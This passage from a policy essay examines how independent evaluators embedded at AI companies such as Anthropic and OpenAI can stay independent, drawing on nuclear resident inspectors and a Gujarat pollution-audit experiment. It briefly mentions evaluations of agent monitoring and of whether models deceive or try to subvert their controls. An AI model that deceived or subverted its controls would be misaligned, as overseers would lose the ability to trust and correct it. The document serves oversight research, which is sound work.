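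Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

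On 16 November, OpenAI named its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, all of which study AI models. Apollo's team will have "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

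| Evaluators | Host | Time inside | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, one person | Anthropic | 3 weeks in March 2026 | Monitoring of AI agents |
| METR and Redwood, two people | OpenAI | 3 weeks in July and August | Monitoring of AI agents |
| METR and Redwood, three people | OpenAI | 6 days in July and August | The Hugging Face break-in |
| METR, six people | Anthropic | Ongoing since October | Risk assessments |
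| Apollo Research, six people | OpenAI | 4 months, announced in November | Whether models try to subvert their controls |
| Transluce | OpenAI | 6 weeks, announced in November | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but reached a similar conclusion. He pointed out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge and instead presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

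A pilot is a sensible way to discover practical problems, and OpenAI may expand this one. But because the pilot has a fixed end date, OpenAI will decide whether to continue it soon after learning what the evaluators found. Anthropic's open-ended arrangement reduces the pressure this puts on evaluators, although the commitment is voluntary and Anthropic could withdraw it.

### Pay, redactions and unresolved concerns

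*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but a unit set up mainly to evaluate Anthropic might. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with developers.

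In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recommended several protections in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving in either direction between auditing and the AI companies would face cooling-off periods. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor, the way a Boeing manager could shop for a willing engineer. They also called for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit.

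Under Amodei's proposal, a company could redact information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to a third party or a security risk, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. But an embarrassing finding is often commercially sensitive too. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators state whether each report's redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo has secured a related right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI.

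Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies grant evaluators' requests for relevant information by default and give a specific reason for any refusal. That would at least leave a record of what the company withheld.

Outside evaluators would send a serious concern first to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board or another oversight body if it remained unresolved. Later arrangements could add a government body. The first step is weak if the officer helped approve the practice in question, so evaluators need to be able to reach the board without the officer's permission.

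Charnock and colleagues also want detailed public reports at least every three months. That pace is reasonable for routine findings but too slow for a dispute about a launch, since OpenAI released Astra 28 days after its first warning. An evaluator who thinks a release is dangerous needs the board's attention that week.

### A second look from colleagues outside

Evaluators who stay at a company for a long time may grow close to the people they check. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff from the same evaluation organisation who work outside the company should periodically review the findings, particularly if the organisation has too few people to rotate evaluators. They cite no test of whether this works.

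A reviewer who doesn't know the company's engineers should help counter the influence of friendship and habit. Such a reviewer can ask why a weakness rated serious in June was rated moderate in September. The reviewer also gives the embedded evaluator an ally, and in Asch's conformity experiments, subjects with an ally were less likely to go along with the group's wrong answers.

Review by an evaluator's colleagues at METR would do little about METR's fear of losing access, because the reviewers would have the same employer and the same reason to stay on good terms with the company. They could also see only what the company agreed to release. After the March visit to Anthropic, Rein's colleagues at METR saw at most a redacted report. A reader of such a report can check its reasoning but may not be able to tell what the evaluator left out.

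Review from a distance can also weaken a finding. A Federal Reserve committee rejected Carmen Segarra's conclusion about Goldman Sachs, by her account without any member speaking to her. The reviewers at an AI company should read the full report and its evidence on the premises, write down their own judgment before discussing it with the embedded team, and record why they soften any finding. A reviewer from another organisation would also help, though that organisation may want access to the company too.

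### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have hosted resident inspectors since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, stations at least two at each plant. Federal rules require the plant to give them office space and the same access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

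A plant that dislikes a finding therefore cannot end the visit, and it does not control the inspectors' pay. Plants' fees cover most of the NRC's budget, but the NRC employs the inspectors and decides where they work.

An NRC inspector may normally stay at one plant for no more than seven years. Inspectors may not own shares in the companies that run the plants, and a federal employee negotiating for a job with a company must step aside from matters that affect it. Managers and specialists from the NRC's regional offices also visit the plants. These visits resemble the second look that GovAI's paper recommends, except that the visitors can examine the plant for themselves.

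No rigorous study seems to have tested whether the seven-year limit keeps inspectors independent. The limit applies nationwide, so researchers have no obvious comparison group of plants without it. The NRC could still compare what inspectors report in their last year at a plant with what their successors report in their first. A sharp rise in reported problems would suggest that the earlier inspector had stopped noticing or reporting them, although newcomers may also report trivial ones.

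An inspector with access and independence can still miss the danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over several years while NRC inspectors were stationed at the plant.

### Paying pollution auditors differently in Gujarat

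The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

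1. Plants could no longer choose their auditors, who received their assignments at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent teams repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had independent teams take measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the independent teams found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

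Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests the rules made the difference rather than the auditors' character.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make an average plant cleaner than about 58% of plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. The regulator could order them to close, so an honest report gave their owners a strong reason to clean up.

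Duflo and colleagues made several changes at once, so their main comparison cannot isolate the effect of each. In terms of the extended Tirole model, the central pool made it harder to reward a lenient auditor, random assignment shortened the relationship, and repeat measurements raised the chance of discovery.

### What could carry over to AI

Repeat measurements are probably the easiest part to copy. Another team can check some facts about an AI company, such as what share of agents' activity a monitor covers or whether the company has fixed a known weakness. If a separate team repeats one in five of an evaluator's tests, chosen at random, it has a 20% chance of rechecking a single softened result. If the evaluator softens five results, the chance that the team rechecks at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

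Judgments about whether a model is safe enough to release are harder to check this way, because two honest experts may disagree. Paying evaluators for matching each other's judgments could make them more likely to go along with a wrong majority, as the group prize did for participants in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment.

Random assignment requires a pool of interchangeable auditors, but few organisations can do this work on AI. METR took part in all three of the early visits, and Rein tested the monitoring at both companies. With so few specialists, a lottery might assign an expert on deception to examine network security. It would be more practical to let the company and its main evaluator agree on terms, and have an outside body choose the team that repeats some of the tests.

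Many evaluators could also double or triple their pay by moving to an AI company, and there are only a few such companies to move to. A central pool would not remove that temptation, and random assignment would help only a little, since an evaluator posted to Anthropic may be hoping for a job at OpenAI, where managers will read the same public report. Long cooling-off periods that covered every developer would address this but discourage people from joining a field that is already short of them. The rule for federal employees is less burdensome. Under it, evaluators who start discussing a job with a company would have to say so and stop assessing it. The prospect of a job does not always encourage leniency, because a company may want to hire the person who found its worst faults.

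The biggest difference is that Gujarat's plants could not refuse an audit. METR took no fee from OpenAI and worried mainly about losing future access, so paying it from a central pool would not have addressed that worry. A legal right of entry like the NRC's would address it directly. An Illinois law, SB 315, takes a step in this direction by requiring large AI developers to have an independent audit of their compliance every year. But the developer hires the auditor, much as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment.
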